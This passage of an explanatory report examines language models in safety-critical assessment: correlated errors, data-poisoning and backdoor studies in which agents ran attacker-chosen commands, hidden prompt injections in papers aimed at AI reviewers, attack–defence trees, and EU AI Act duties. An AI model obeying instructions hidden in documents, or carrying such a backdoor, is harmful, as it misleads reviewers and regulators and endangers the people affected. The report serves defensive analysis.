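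The 90% figure applies only if the analyst who goes first keeps the full schedule. If managers cut that analyst's time by the same 40% as the reviewer's, the formula gives 67%, slightly worse than reviewing a draft. Under Siddique's assumptions, a company therefore gains nothing by having the analyst go first if it also shortens the schedule.

### When author, reviewer and regulator miss the same hazard

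Normally, an engineer at the company writes a safety analysis, an outside assessor reviews it, and a regulator examines it. All three might ask the same language model what the analysis might be missing. If the model tends to overlook a fire in a room that holds the power cables for both pumps, its answers may falsely reassure all three. This would be a common-cause failure, even though the three people work for separate organisations.

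The size of the problem depends on how often the checkers miss hazards and how strongly their misses go together. Let each of two checkers miss a share *p* of hazards, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is what independent checkers would miss. The second is the extra from shared blind spots. If each misses 5% and they are independent, both miss 0.25%. If *r* is 0.6, both miss

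0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.031,

or 3.1%, about twelve times as much. A company that counted on independence would expect one hazard in 400 to get past both checkers, when in fact about one in 32 would. When the first checker misses a hazard, the second misses it 62% of the time.

Ghanem (2026) makes the same argument about software security in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Under IEEE 1012, a widely used standard for checking software, a reviewer's independence depends on technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two organisations can meet all three conditions and still use the same model. Adding a person does not restore independence if that person consults the model first, as with the fuel depot's technician.

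### Programs that fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who developed STPA, tested 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. As Ghanem recounts, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. With independent failures, a system that ran several of the programs and took a vote would have been extremely reliable.

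The programmers did not need to copy each other for this to happen, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 90% of hazards are easy, and each analyst misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard, and each analyst misses 41%. Each then misses 5% overall. Two analysts who never communicate will both miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%,

which is nearly seven times the 0.25% that independence predicts. Replacing language models with people therefore would not bring the correlation down to zero. The useful comparison is between the correlation among models and the correlation among people.

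Ghanem cites two 2026 papers that repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial shared failure. He expects models to be worse than people in this respect, because a model that tends to produce a certain flaw will also tend not to recognize it as a flaw.

### How strongly models' errors correlate

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. The 60% can't be used as *r* in the formula because it doesn't include how often both models are wrong.

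Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between pairs was 0.46 on a mixture of tests and 0.38 on a harder one. If two checkers each missed 5% of hazards and their misses were correlated to the same degree, they would both miss the same 2.1% to 2.4% of hazards, eight to ten times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent.

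Other kinds of error show a similar or stronger pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models estimating quantities, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. These are correlations between the sizes of errors, not between hits and misses, so they should not be used in the formula either.

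None of these studies used hazard analyses. The correlation could be higher for hazard analyses, because a hazard in an unusual plant may be harder for every model than an exam question, or lower, because models may vary more on open-ended work. Nothing in the results supports treating two models as independent, and the forecasting study suggests that two people would be much closer to independent.

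### Remedies

Buying the second model from another company is the easiest change and probably helps least. On Chen's mixed tests, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different ones. By the formula, changing supplier would cut the share of hazards that both models miss from about 2.8% to 2.4%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for their diversity. Models in these groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than those in other groups, but the difference could be due to chance.

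Adding more models also has limits. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger group failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on 17 problems, but it is a reason to be wary of extending the two-checker formula to an author, a reviewer and a regulator.

How a company combines the models' answers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Hazard analysts can list every hazard that any model proposes and examine each one instead of taking a vote, which makes a second model more useful for suggesting hazards than for approving someone else's list. The drawback is that they have to read a lot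 of nonsense. If only 19% to 37% of the scenarios make sense, as in the process-plant study, an engineer reads about three to five for each good one.

Using a different method can help more than using a different model. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate software requirements into two different formal notations. When both translations were wrong, they shared the same error less often than two translations into one notation did. The rate fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of problems and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. Rule-based software differs even more from a language model. A program that traces every power cable on the plant's drawings will find the shared room whether or not any model flags it, though it finds only the kind of problem its makers designed it to find.

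The best-supported change to the order of work is to have people finish their own analysis before they see the AI's, which keeps the two lists separate. Siddique's figures can't show how large the benefit is, but the case for it doesn't depend on them, because a draft cannot influence someone who has not read it. However, the company still pays for a full human analysis and saves little time.

A company can also measure whether a reviewer shares the author's blind spots. Ghanem proposes comparing how often the reviewer misses the author's own errors with how often it misses errors planted by someone else. Suppose a reviewing model misses 10% of the flaws that human experts planted but 40% of those the drafting model made. The ratio is four, so four times as many of the drafting model's flaws will get through as the company would estimate from the planted ones alone.

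To calculate the ratio, someone has to find the drafting model's errors without relying on a similar model. That means paying experts to analyse at least a sample of systems from scratch. The experts should keep those analyses private, because Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that published test cases can end up in the training data of later models.

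## Attacks that arrive through a shared model

When a language model overlooks a hazard by accident, it may do so for everyone who uses it. An attacker could try to cause the same failure on purpose, and could choose a hazard that people are also likely to miss. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial general-purpose models inherently widen a system's *attack surface*, all the points at which an adversary can influence it. The paper is about military intelligence and targeting, but most of its argument applies equally to a hospital or a nuclear regulator.

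### The argument and its premises

Khlaaf and colleagues rely on four main premises.

1. Developers train models on text from the public web, where an attacker can plant material. Security researchers call this *data poisoning*.
2. Armed forces adapt commercial models that the public can also use. The adapted version may inherit a weakness from the original, and an attacker can study the original in advance.
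3. Customers cannot trace all of the training data, or the people who labelled it and rated the model's answers, so they cannot rule out tampering. Safety-critical systems normally require such tracing.
4. Attackers can always construct inputs that work against all existing models, so they can get past any fine-tuning or safeguards that a customer adds.

These attacks are more serious when users depend on one supplier, because a single attack could reach many of them. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial models. They concede that a purely military model would still make mistakes, and that attackers could extract its training data by studying its answers.

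A general-purpose model clearly gives attackers some ways in that the pump-order form with menus does not. Attackers can poison the model's training data, and the model may follow instructions that it finds in a document. How much a model adds depends on how well the premises hold.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, because they are trained on more data and the attacker would have to control more of it.

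Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to write gibberish after a certain phrase.

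The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not reliably at any size with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of the text, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

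This makes filtering harder. If an attacker planted 25,000 such documents and the developer's filter removed 99% of them, the remaining 250 would still have been enough in this experiment.

Gibberish is a very narrow test, however, because a pharmacist would notice it at once, whereas an attacker who wanted to hurt patients would need the model to make a plausible mistake. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safeguards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make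 a frontier model leak data.

A follow-up a year later answered part of this. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the initial training data of three small models, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was ordinary-looking text, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The attack worked better on larger models, and the clean training did not remove the backdoor.

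The 92.7% result required about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests, and that figure comes from a single training run. Together, the two experiments show that a few documents can plant a simple behaviour and that a harmful behaviour can survive later training. They do not show that a few documents can reliably plant a harmful behaviour in a finished product.

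An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that attackers could feasibly do this through public discussion pages. It also presents a method for estimating how much planted text survives when developers collect and clean their data.

Integrators face a similar risk when they fine-tune a model. In 161 training runs on a small open-weight model, *SilentCall* (2026) found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, so adding clean examples gave no protection. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor on their own could do so reliably when mixed with clean ones. An integrator who checks examples one at a time can therefore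 underestimate the effect of training on the whole set.

Backdoors also undermine the tests that integrators otherwise depend on. The rule of three applies only if tests resemble actual use, but an attacker decides when the trigger appears. Even 300,000 tests without a failure provide little reassurance about a trigger that none of them contained. General ability tests may not reveal a backdoor either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models, which had 4 billion weights, averaged 58.5% on such tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

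### Reused weights and shared suppliers

A flaw in one model could spread to many others if fine-tuning leaves it in place, because many models descend from a few originals. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) traced 109,211 models on Hugging Face and found that 90.1% came from 161 originals. They started from models used in applications and followed the chains of fine-tuning, a method that over-represents large families of models. Most of the applications had attracted little interest, so the figure is weak evidence about models used in hospitals or power plants.

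Ma and colleagues' results also support the premise about tracing. They could identify where a dataset came from, or what others had derived from it, in only 68 cases, about 3% of the datasets. Missing records are not evidence of tampering, though. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that the feasibility of such infiltration is less studied.

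Ordinary software has supply-chain problems too. Ma and colleagues found that 49% of the applications they studied depended on software libraries with known vulnerabilities. An integrator can look up these vulnerabilities in public databases and often install a corrected version of the library, but no comparable database exists for flaws in models and datasets.

One reply to Khlaaf and colleagues is that a large developer can secure a model better than each hospital could. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. A large developer can also pay for security specialists and correct a hosted model for every customer at once. These advantages are real, but systems that share the model could still fail simultaneously.

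Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own model, and each has a 2% chance of a successful attack in any year. On average, two hospitals a year will suffer one. If all 100 instead use a provider with a 0.5% chance, each hospital's risk falls by three quarters. But when an attack succeeds, about once in 200 years, it can affect all 100 hospitals at once, leaving none able to take over the others' work. A single hospital would reasonably choose the provider, but a national health service might still want some hospitals to use a different model.

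The comparison also depends on the hospitals' own models being independent, which is doubtful if they all downloaded versions of the same original model. A provider with many customers is a more attractive target, so its better defences have to withstand more determined attackers.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

An attacker can target a model without access to its training data by writing a document that the model will read. A language model receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions in the document. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.

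In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identifies 18 such papers on the preprint website arXiv. White text or tiny print made the instructions invisible to people. Ten papers told the model to write a positive review, three told it to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave it a detailed outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

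One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a fair trap would not benefit the author. Such a trap could, for example, tell the model to review a different paper.

The 18 papers show that people attempted the attack, but not that it changed any decision. Lin cites research in which inserted text raised the average score of AI-written reviews from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

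Better evidence from real use came in 2026. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) put hidden instructions into every submitted paper to identify reviewers who were using AI when they should not have been. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because of violations by 398 reviewers. The organisers wanted to expose the use of AI, not to change a verdict. But hundreds of reviewers submitted text that showed they had used AI, although they were free to edit what the model wrote.

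This also bears on whether attacks carry over between models, because the organisers could not have known which model each reviewer would use. Lin cites a 98.6% success rate for hidden instructions across different models. Such attacks clearly carry over, but Lin's failed attempt is a reason to doubt Khlaaf and colleagues' claim that attackers can always make them work.

### Four routes into a safety assessment

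A supplier that wants its product approved has much the same motive as an author who wants a paper accepted. It could hide an instruction in a test report telling any AI assistant to describe the results as satisfactory. The table describes this attack route and three others. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) analyses similar routes for a hospital assistant.

| Route | What an attacker might do | What people have demonstrated | What remains an inference |
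|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teach the model to omit a hazard whenever a certain component appears | Gibberish from models of up to 13 billion weights; harmful commands from smaller agents | A subtle omission; any effect on a frontier model |
| Retrieved document | Alter a page or record that the assistant searches | In 2023 the researcher Arvind Narayanan used hidden text on web pages to make Microsoft's Bing give false information | The same attack on a plant's own records, which fewer people can edit |
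| Submitted file | Hide instructions in a report | Hidden instructions affected real AI-assisted reviews of research papers | A regulator approving an unsafe design as a result |
| Provider's service | Replace the model or change its instructions | Nagaraja and Bahsi analyse this on paper only | Altered answers reaching many customers at once |

An attack through the submitted file is the most immediate concern because the attacker needs no technical access, the assessor has to open the file, and the method has already worked on reviewers doing a similar job. Poisoning the training data would take much more effort, and the attacker would have to guess years ahead which models the assessors would use.

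### An attack–defence tree

An *attack–defence tree* is a diagram that helps engineers decide where to add defences. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the steps that lead to it branch out below. At some branches the attacker needs only one of several steps to succeed, and at others every step must succeed. Engineers then attach each defence to the steps it would make harder.

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew attack trees for an imaginary assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. They identified five types of attack that could serve one goal, interfering with medical care, including prompt injection and tampering with the model. They scored each step with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The score depends on whether the attacker can work remotely, how complicated the attack is, what access it requires and whether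 a legitimate user has to do something. Scores can reach 3.89, and a higher score means an easier attack.

To carry out a prompt injection, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model. There are five ways to do this: hijacking a user's account (2.84), taking over a user's device (3.89), being a malicious user (2.84), stealing an access key (2.07) or intercepting the connection (2.22). The attacker will choose the easiest, so this stage scores 3.89. The injection itself also scores 3.89. Both stages have to succeed, so the harder one, with the lower score, sets the score for the whole path:

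min(max(2.84, 3.89, 2.84, 2.07, 2.22), 3.89) = 3.89.

The table shows how different defences change the result.

| Defence | Getting in | Injection | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Secure users' devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Clean up inputs and separate instructions from data | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Secure all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Secure all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

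Securing only the devices helps least, because the attacker can hijack an account instead. Protecting the injection step works better, since all five ways in lead to it, and it may also cost less. Securing all five ways in gives the lowest score. This also lowers the injection score, because the method assumes that an attacker who struggles to get in will find the next step harder too.

Human approval adds nothing to the score in the last row, but this is a result of the arithmetic, not evidence that approval is useless. Nagaraja and Bahsi still value it as a final safeguard for important medical actions. They caution that the scores are for ranking and comparing. A fall from 3.89 to 1.62 does not mean that attacks become 58% less likely, especially as the scores are based on known flaws in other software that seemed similar.

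The same reasoning applies to a safety assessment. To get a serious hazard left out of an approved hazard analysis, the attacker must influence the model by any of the four routes. The attack succeeds only if the people involved also fail to find the hazard. The next table shows how far each defence would block each route.

| Defence | Training data | Retrieved document | Submitted file | Provider's service |
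|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Separating instructions from data | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Restricted permissions | No | No | No | No |
| A second, unrelated model | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| People list the hazards before they consult any AI | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |

The last defence helps most because it protects people's own search for hazards, which an attacker has to get past on all four routes. It helps less against an altered document if people also read and believe it.

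### What the other defences can do

*Provenance records* show where data and models came from and who has changed them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, recommends them along with better filtering and continual monitoring of a model's outputs. They are useful for an internal document store, where a hospital or plant can record every edit. For model weights, a digital signature can confirm that the integrator received the file that the developer released, but a model that the developer trained on poisoned text will also pass this check. Records also do not help with a supplier's report, because its source is already known.

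Separating instructions from data means marking which text the model should follow and which it should only read. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate one form of this, separate input fields, as very cheap. Separation makes hidden instructions harder to use, but it cannot guarantee that the model will ignore them, because the model still has to interpret the marks. It also does not protect against a backdoor learned in training.

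Assessors can also screen files before a model processes them. Lin describes a check in which ordinary software extracts the text from a file and a second program reads it from an image of the same page. If the extracted text contains words that the second program did not find, someone may have hidden them. A regulator could run this check without help from the model's developer. It would not catch a false test result or an instruction in normal print, though a human reader might notice the instruction.

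Restricting permissions is the most dependable defence when a model can take actions. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents with minimal access, allowing only approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. Like the fuel depot's float switch, these limits work whatever caused the model to misbehave. But they do not protect a hazard analysis, because an assistant with access only to the report can still leave out the fire in the cable room.

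A second model should run on a separate service, because it helps most when the attacker has compromised only one provider. It helps less if both models learned from the same poisoned web pages or read the same file containing a hidden instruction. For established facts, a separate reference is a better check than another model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes flagging a model's implausible answers by checking them against a structured database of medical knowledge. A hospital could check a drug dose this way, provided that the attacker could not also edit the database. This kind of check is more limited for a new reactor, because no such database lists all of its hazards.

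## How the EU AI Act divides duties between developer and integrator

Integrators often need information that only the developer has, and developers have so far volunteered little of it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes sharing some of it a legal duty. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened that duty but postponed it, along with the rest of the Act's rules for high-risk products.

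Suppose a firm sells a product that protects water mains, using a language model it buys access to from a developer. The model reads sensor alarms and technicians' messages, judges whether a rise in pressure is dangerous, and can stop the pumps before a pipe bursts. Under the Act, anyone who puts a model or an AI system on the market under their own name is a *provider*, so the developer is the provider of the model and the firm is the provider of the AI system that uses it.

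| Role | The Act's term | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | The AI company | Document the model; do more if the model poses "systemic risk" |
| Integrator | Provider of a high-risk AI system, or "downstream provider" | The firm | Manage risks, test and document the product, write instructions, monitor it after sale |
| Operator | Deployer | The water company | Follow the instructions, oversee the product, keep its logs for at least six months |

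*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) defends this division by arguing that duties should go to whoever controls a risk and can foresee it. A water company that built the product itself would have the duties of both integrator and operator.

### When a use is high-risk

Article 6 of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system in such a product is high-risk if it is a *safety component* and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introduction mentions systems that monitor water pressure, so the firm's product almost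 certainly qualifies.

Under the Omnibus's new definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance unrelated to safety do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The firm therefore could not avoid the rules by advertising its product as an "operator's assistant" if the model could still stop the pumps. Britain's rule for medical scribes, by contrast, depends on what the maker claims about the product.

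A tool that only drafts the waterworks' hazard analysis is not a component of the product or the plant, so it would probably fall outside the definition even if it left out a serious hazard.

The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* in May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

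### Why a machine differs from a waterworks

The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I. For products in Section B, the EU instead writes similar requirements into each industry's own law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules.

| Product containing the model | Where the Act lists it | Do the Act's rules on sharing information (Article 25) apply? |
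|---|---|---|
| Pressure protection at a waterworks | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Syringe-pump software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Collision avoidance in a factory robot | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |
| Voice control of a car's steering | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |

For machines, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act provisions they must reflect, listed in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, include those on risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and incident reporting, but not Article 25, which obliges suppliers to help integrators. A robot maker could therefore have to meet much the same technical requirements as the waterworks firm without the same right to the developer's help. *Machinery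 Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

### What the developer must document

Article 53 applies to the model, whatever product it ends up in. The developer must give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content:

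- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence;
- the model's architecture and number of weights;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to integrate the model;
- the type and origin of the training and test data, and how the developer selected them.

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the developer must record test results in a separate file for the authorities. Annex XII does not mention test results, so a national inspector could obtain results that the firm selling the waterworks product has never seen. Article 53 also exempts developers of free and open-source models from both kinds of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

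An integrator that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which are not binding, suggest that this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations would have a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose the firm trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, one pass through the examples takes

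6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is about 550,000 times below the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning will hardly ever make an integrator responsible for the model as well as the product.

The amount of computation is a poor guide to safety, however, since even light fine-tuning can erode a model's safeguards. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining the threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. This would catch more of the risky changes, but an integrator would find it harder to know in advance whether its changes were covered.

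### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* also lists these duties. These measures could help the waterworks indirectly, for instance by making it harder for an attacker to alter the model.

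A model's misreading of a pressure alarm is probably not a systemic risk under the Act, even if hundreds of waterworks use the same model. The Act's definition does include harm to public safety that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which seems to describe a common-cause failure. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models misread numbers too.

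Developers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk and concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The transparency chapter is more useful for ordinary safety-critical products, because developers who sign it agree to answer integrators' requests for necessary further information, normally within 14 days.

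The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines the Code's commitment on who is responsible for risk. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist. The commitment requires developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. Developers must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. All four responsibilities lie within the developer. Someone there would own the risk that the model helps a hacker, but the commitment does not make anyone responsible for the risk that it misreads an alarm at a waterworks.

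### Article 25 and excluded uses

Article 25 applies differently to a firm that bought a model than to one that bought a finished AI system. A firm that bought a model and built a product around it is the provider of that product from the start. The firm and the model's developer must sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully with the Act.

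If the firm instead bought a finished system, such as an office chatbot, and used it to protect the mains, the change of purpose would make the firm the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker would no longer be responsible for that system under the Act, but would have to cooperate. Under the Omnibus amendments, included in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this means providing adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing.

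The maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A recommendation, like OpenAI's advice about Whisper, might not be clear enough. If the firm turns the system into a high-risk one despite a clear exclusion, it takes on all of a provider's duties and loses the right to the maker's help.

The rule on written agreements has no such exception, so a developer that sells a *model* for high-risk use cannot exclude the duty in its terms, but it can refuse to sell for that use. A firm that used the model anyway would breach its contract and lack the written agreement that the Act requires. The same rule covers open-weight models, but a firm that downloads one from a public website may have nobody to sign an agreement with.

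The Omnibus also added fines for breaching either duty. The Act caps such fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies. Larger penalties give developers a reason to cooperate, but also make excluding high-risk uses altogether more attractive. Exclusion would be useful if it kept unsuitable models out of waterworks, but harmful if firms quietly used the models anyway, without the developer's help.

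### What applies in December 2026

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for integrators (Article 53) and systemic-risk duties (Article 55) | Developer | Since 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, from 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses such as water supply, including written agreements | Integrator, operator and the developer as supplier | 2 December 2027 |
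| High-risk rules for products in Annex I, Section A | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent technical requirements for machines | Machine maker | By 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026 the firm can therefore ask for the Annex XII documentation for a recent model, but it cannot yet insist on a written agreement under Article 25. The EU has been able to enforce the developers' duties since August 2026.

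The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. Authorities presume that a firm following a *harmonised standard* meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. It covers *quality management*, the way a provider organises its work. The others are still in development. The waterworks firm can use the first standard to arrange its procedures, but still has no harmonised standard for showing that a language model is accurate enough to control pumps. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, and following the Code of Practice does not bring the same legal presumption.

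Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus for delaying the rules on high-risk systems without reducing their excessive demands. The delay also lets the firm keep selling a product type without meeting those rules if it sells the first unit before 2 December 2027 and does not change the design significantly. Products intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Replacing the language model might count as a significant change, so the firm would have a reason to keep an old model even after the developer had corrected its faults.

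### Liability after an accident

A revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply, through each member state's law, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. A family whose home flooded after a main burst could claim compensation under the Directive, but the water company could not use it to claim for its own pipes.

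The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. The Directive counts software and necessary digital services as components, so a hosted language model should qualify. A component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the larger product's design or in the instructions that product's manufacturer gave it.

If the model reads "16 bar" as "6 bar" and leaves the pumps running, the family could claim that the model was defective. The developer could answer that the firm should never have relied on a language model without an independent pressure switch. If a court found both at fault, the family could recover the full amount from either, and the two companies would have to divide the cost. A clause in the developer's terms cannot limit what the developer owes the family, though it may affect each company's share. Excluding high-risk uses may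 also protect the developer less in such a claim than under the AI Act, because a court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product.

Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model becomes a manufacturer under the Directive. They suggest keeping an unmodified copy so that investigators can test whether an error came from the original model. This would work well for one of their examples, an assistant that endangers maintenance workers by relying on outdated manuals. It would work less well if investigators ran only standard tests, because a model can pass those and still misread a technician's abbreviations.

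The Directive could also bring out information that the firm never obtained, but only after the main has burst. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for such a law.

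### Can integrators get the information by contract?

The main criticism of the Act's division of duties is that integrators are responsible for things they cannot know. Article 10, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems that involve training AI models to use training data of adequate quality. It is unclear how this applies to a firm that buys a model trained by someone else. If the firm must vouch for the original data, it will need more than a summary of their type and origin. If it must vouch only for its own test data, nobody has to show that the original data were suitable for a waterworks.

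The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) tested the usual reply that developers will have to supply the information if integrators refuse to buy without it. It examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is", gave no warranty of quality or accuracy, and excluded most kinds of damages. Most limited any remaining liability to $200 or less, or to the price the customer had paid. Anthropic's terms at the time also required business customers to cover almost any claim arising from their use of its models.

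Those terms are three years old and predate the Act, so they are not evidence of what developers offer now. The 2026 findings of Barrett and colleagues on safety cases and of Coldicutt and colleagues on supply chains are not much more encouraging, though they concern information rather than contract terms.

From December 2027, the waterworks firm will at least have legal backing when it negotiates. The table shows what the firm might ask for.

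| What the firm needs to know | Annex XII minimum | What a contract could add |
|---|---|---|
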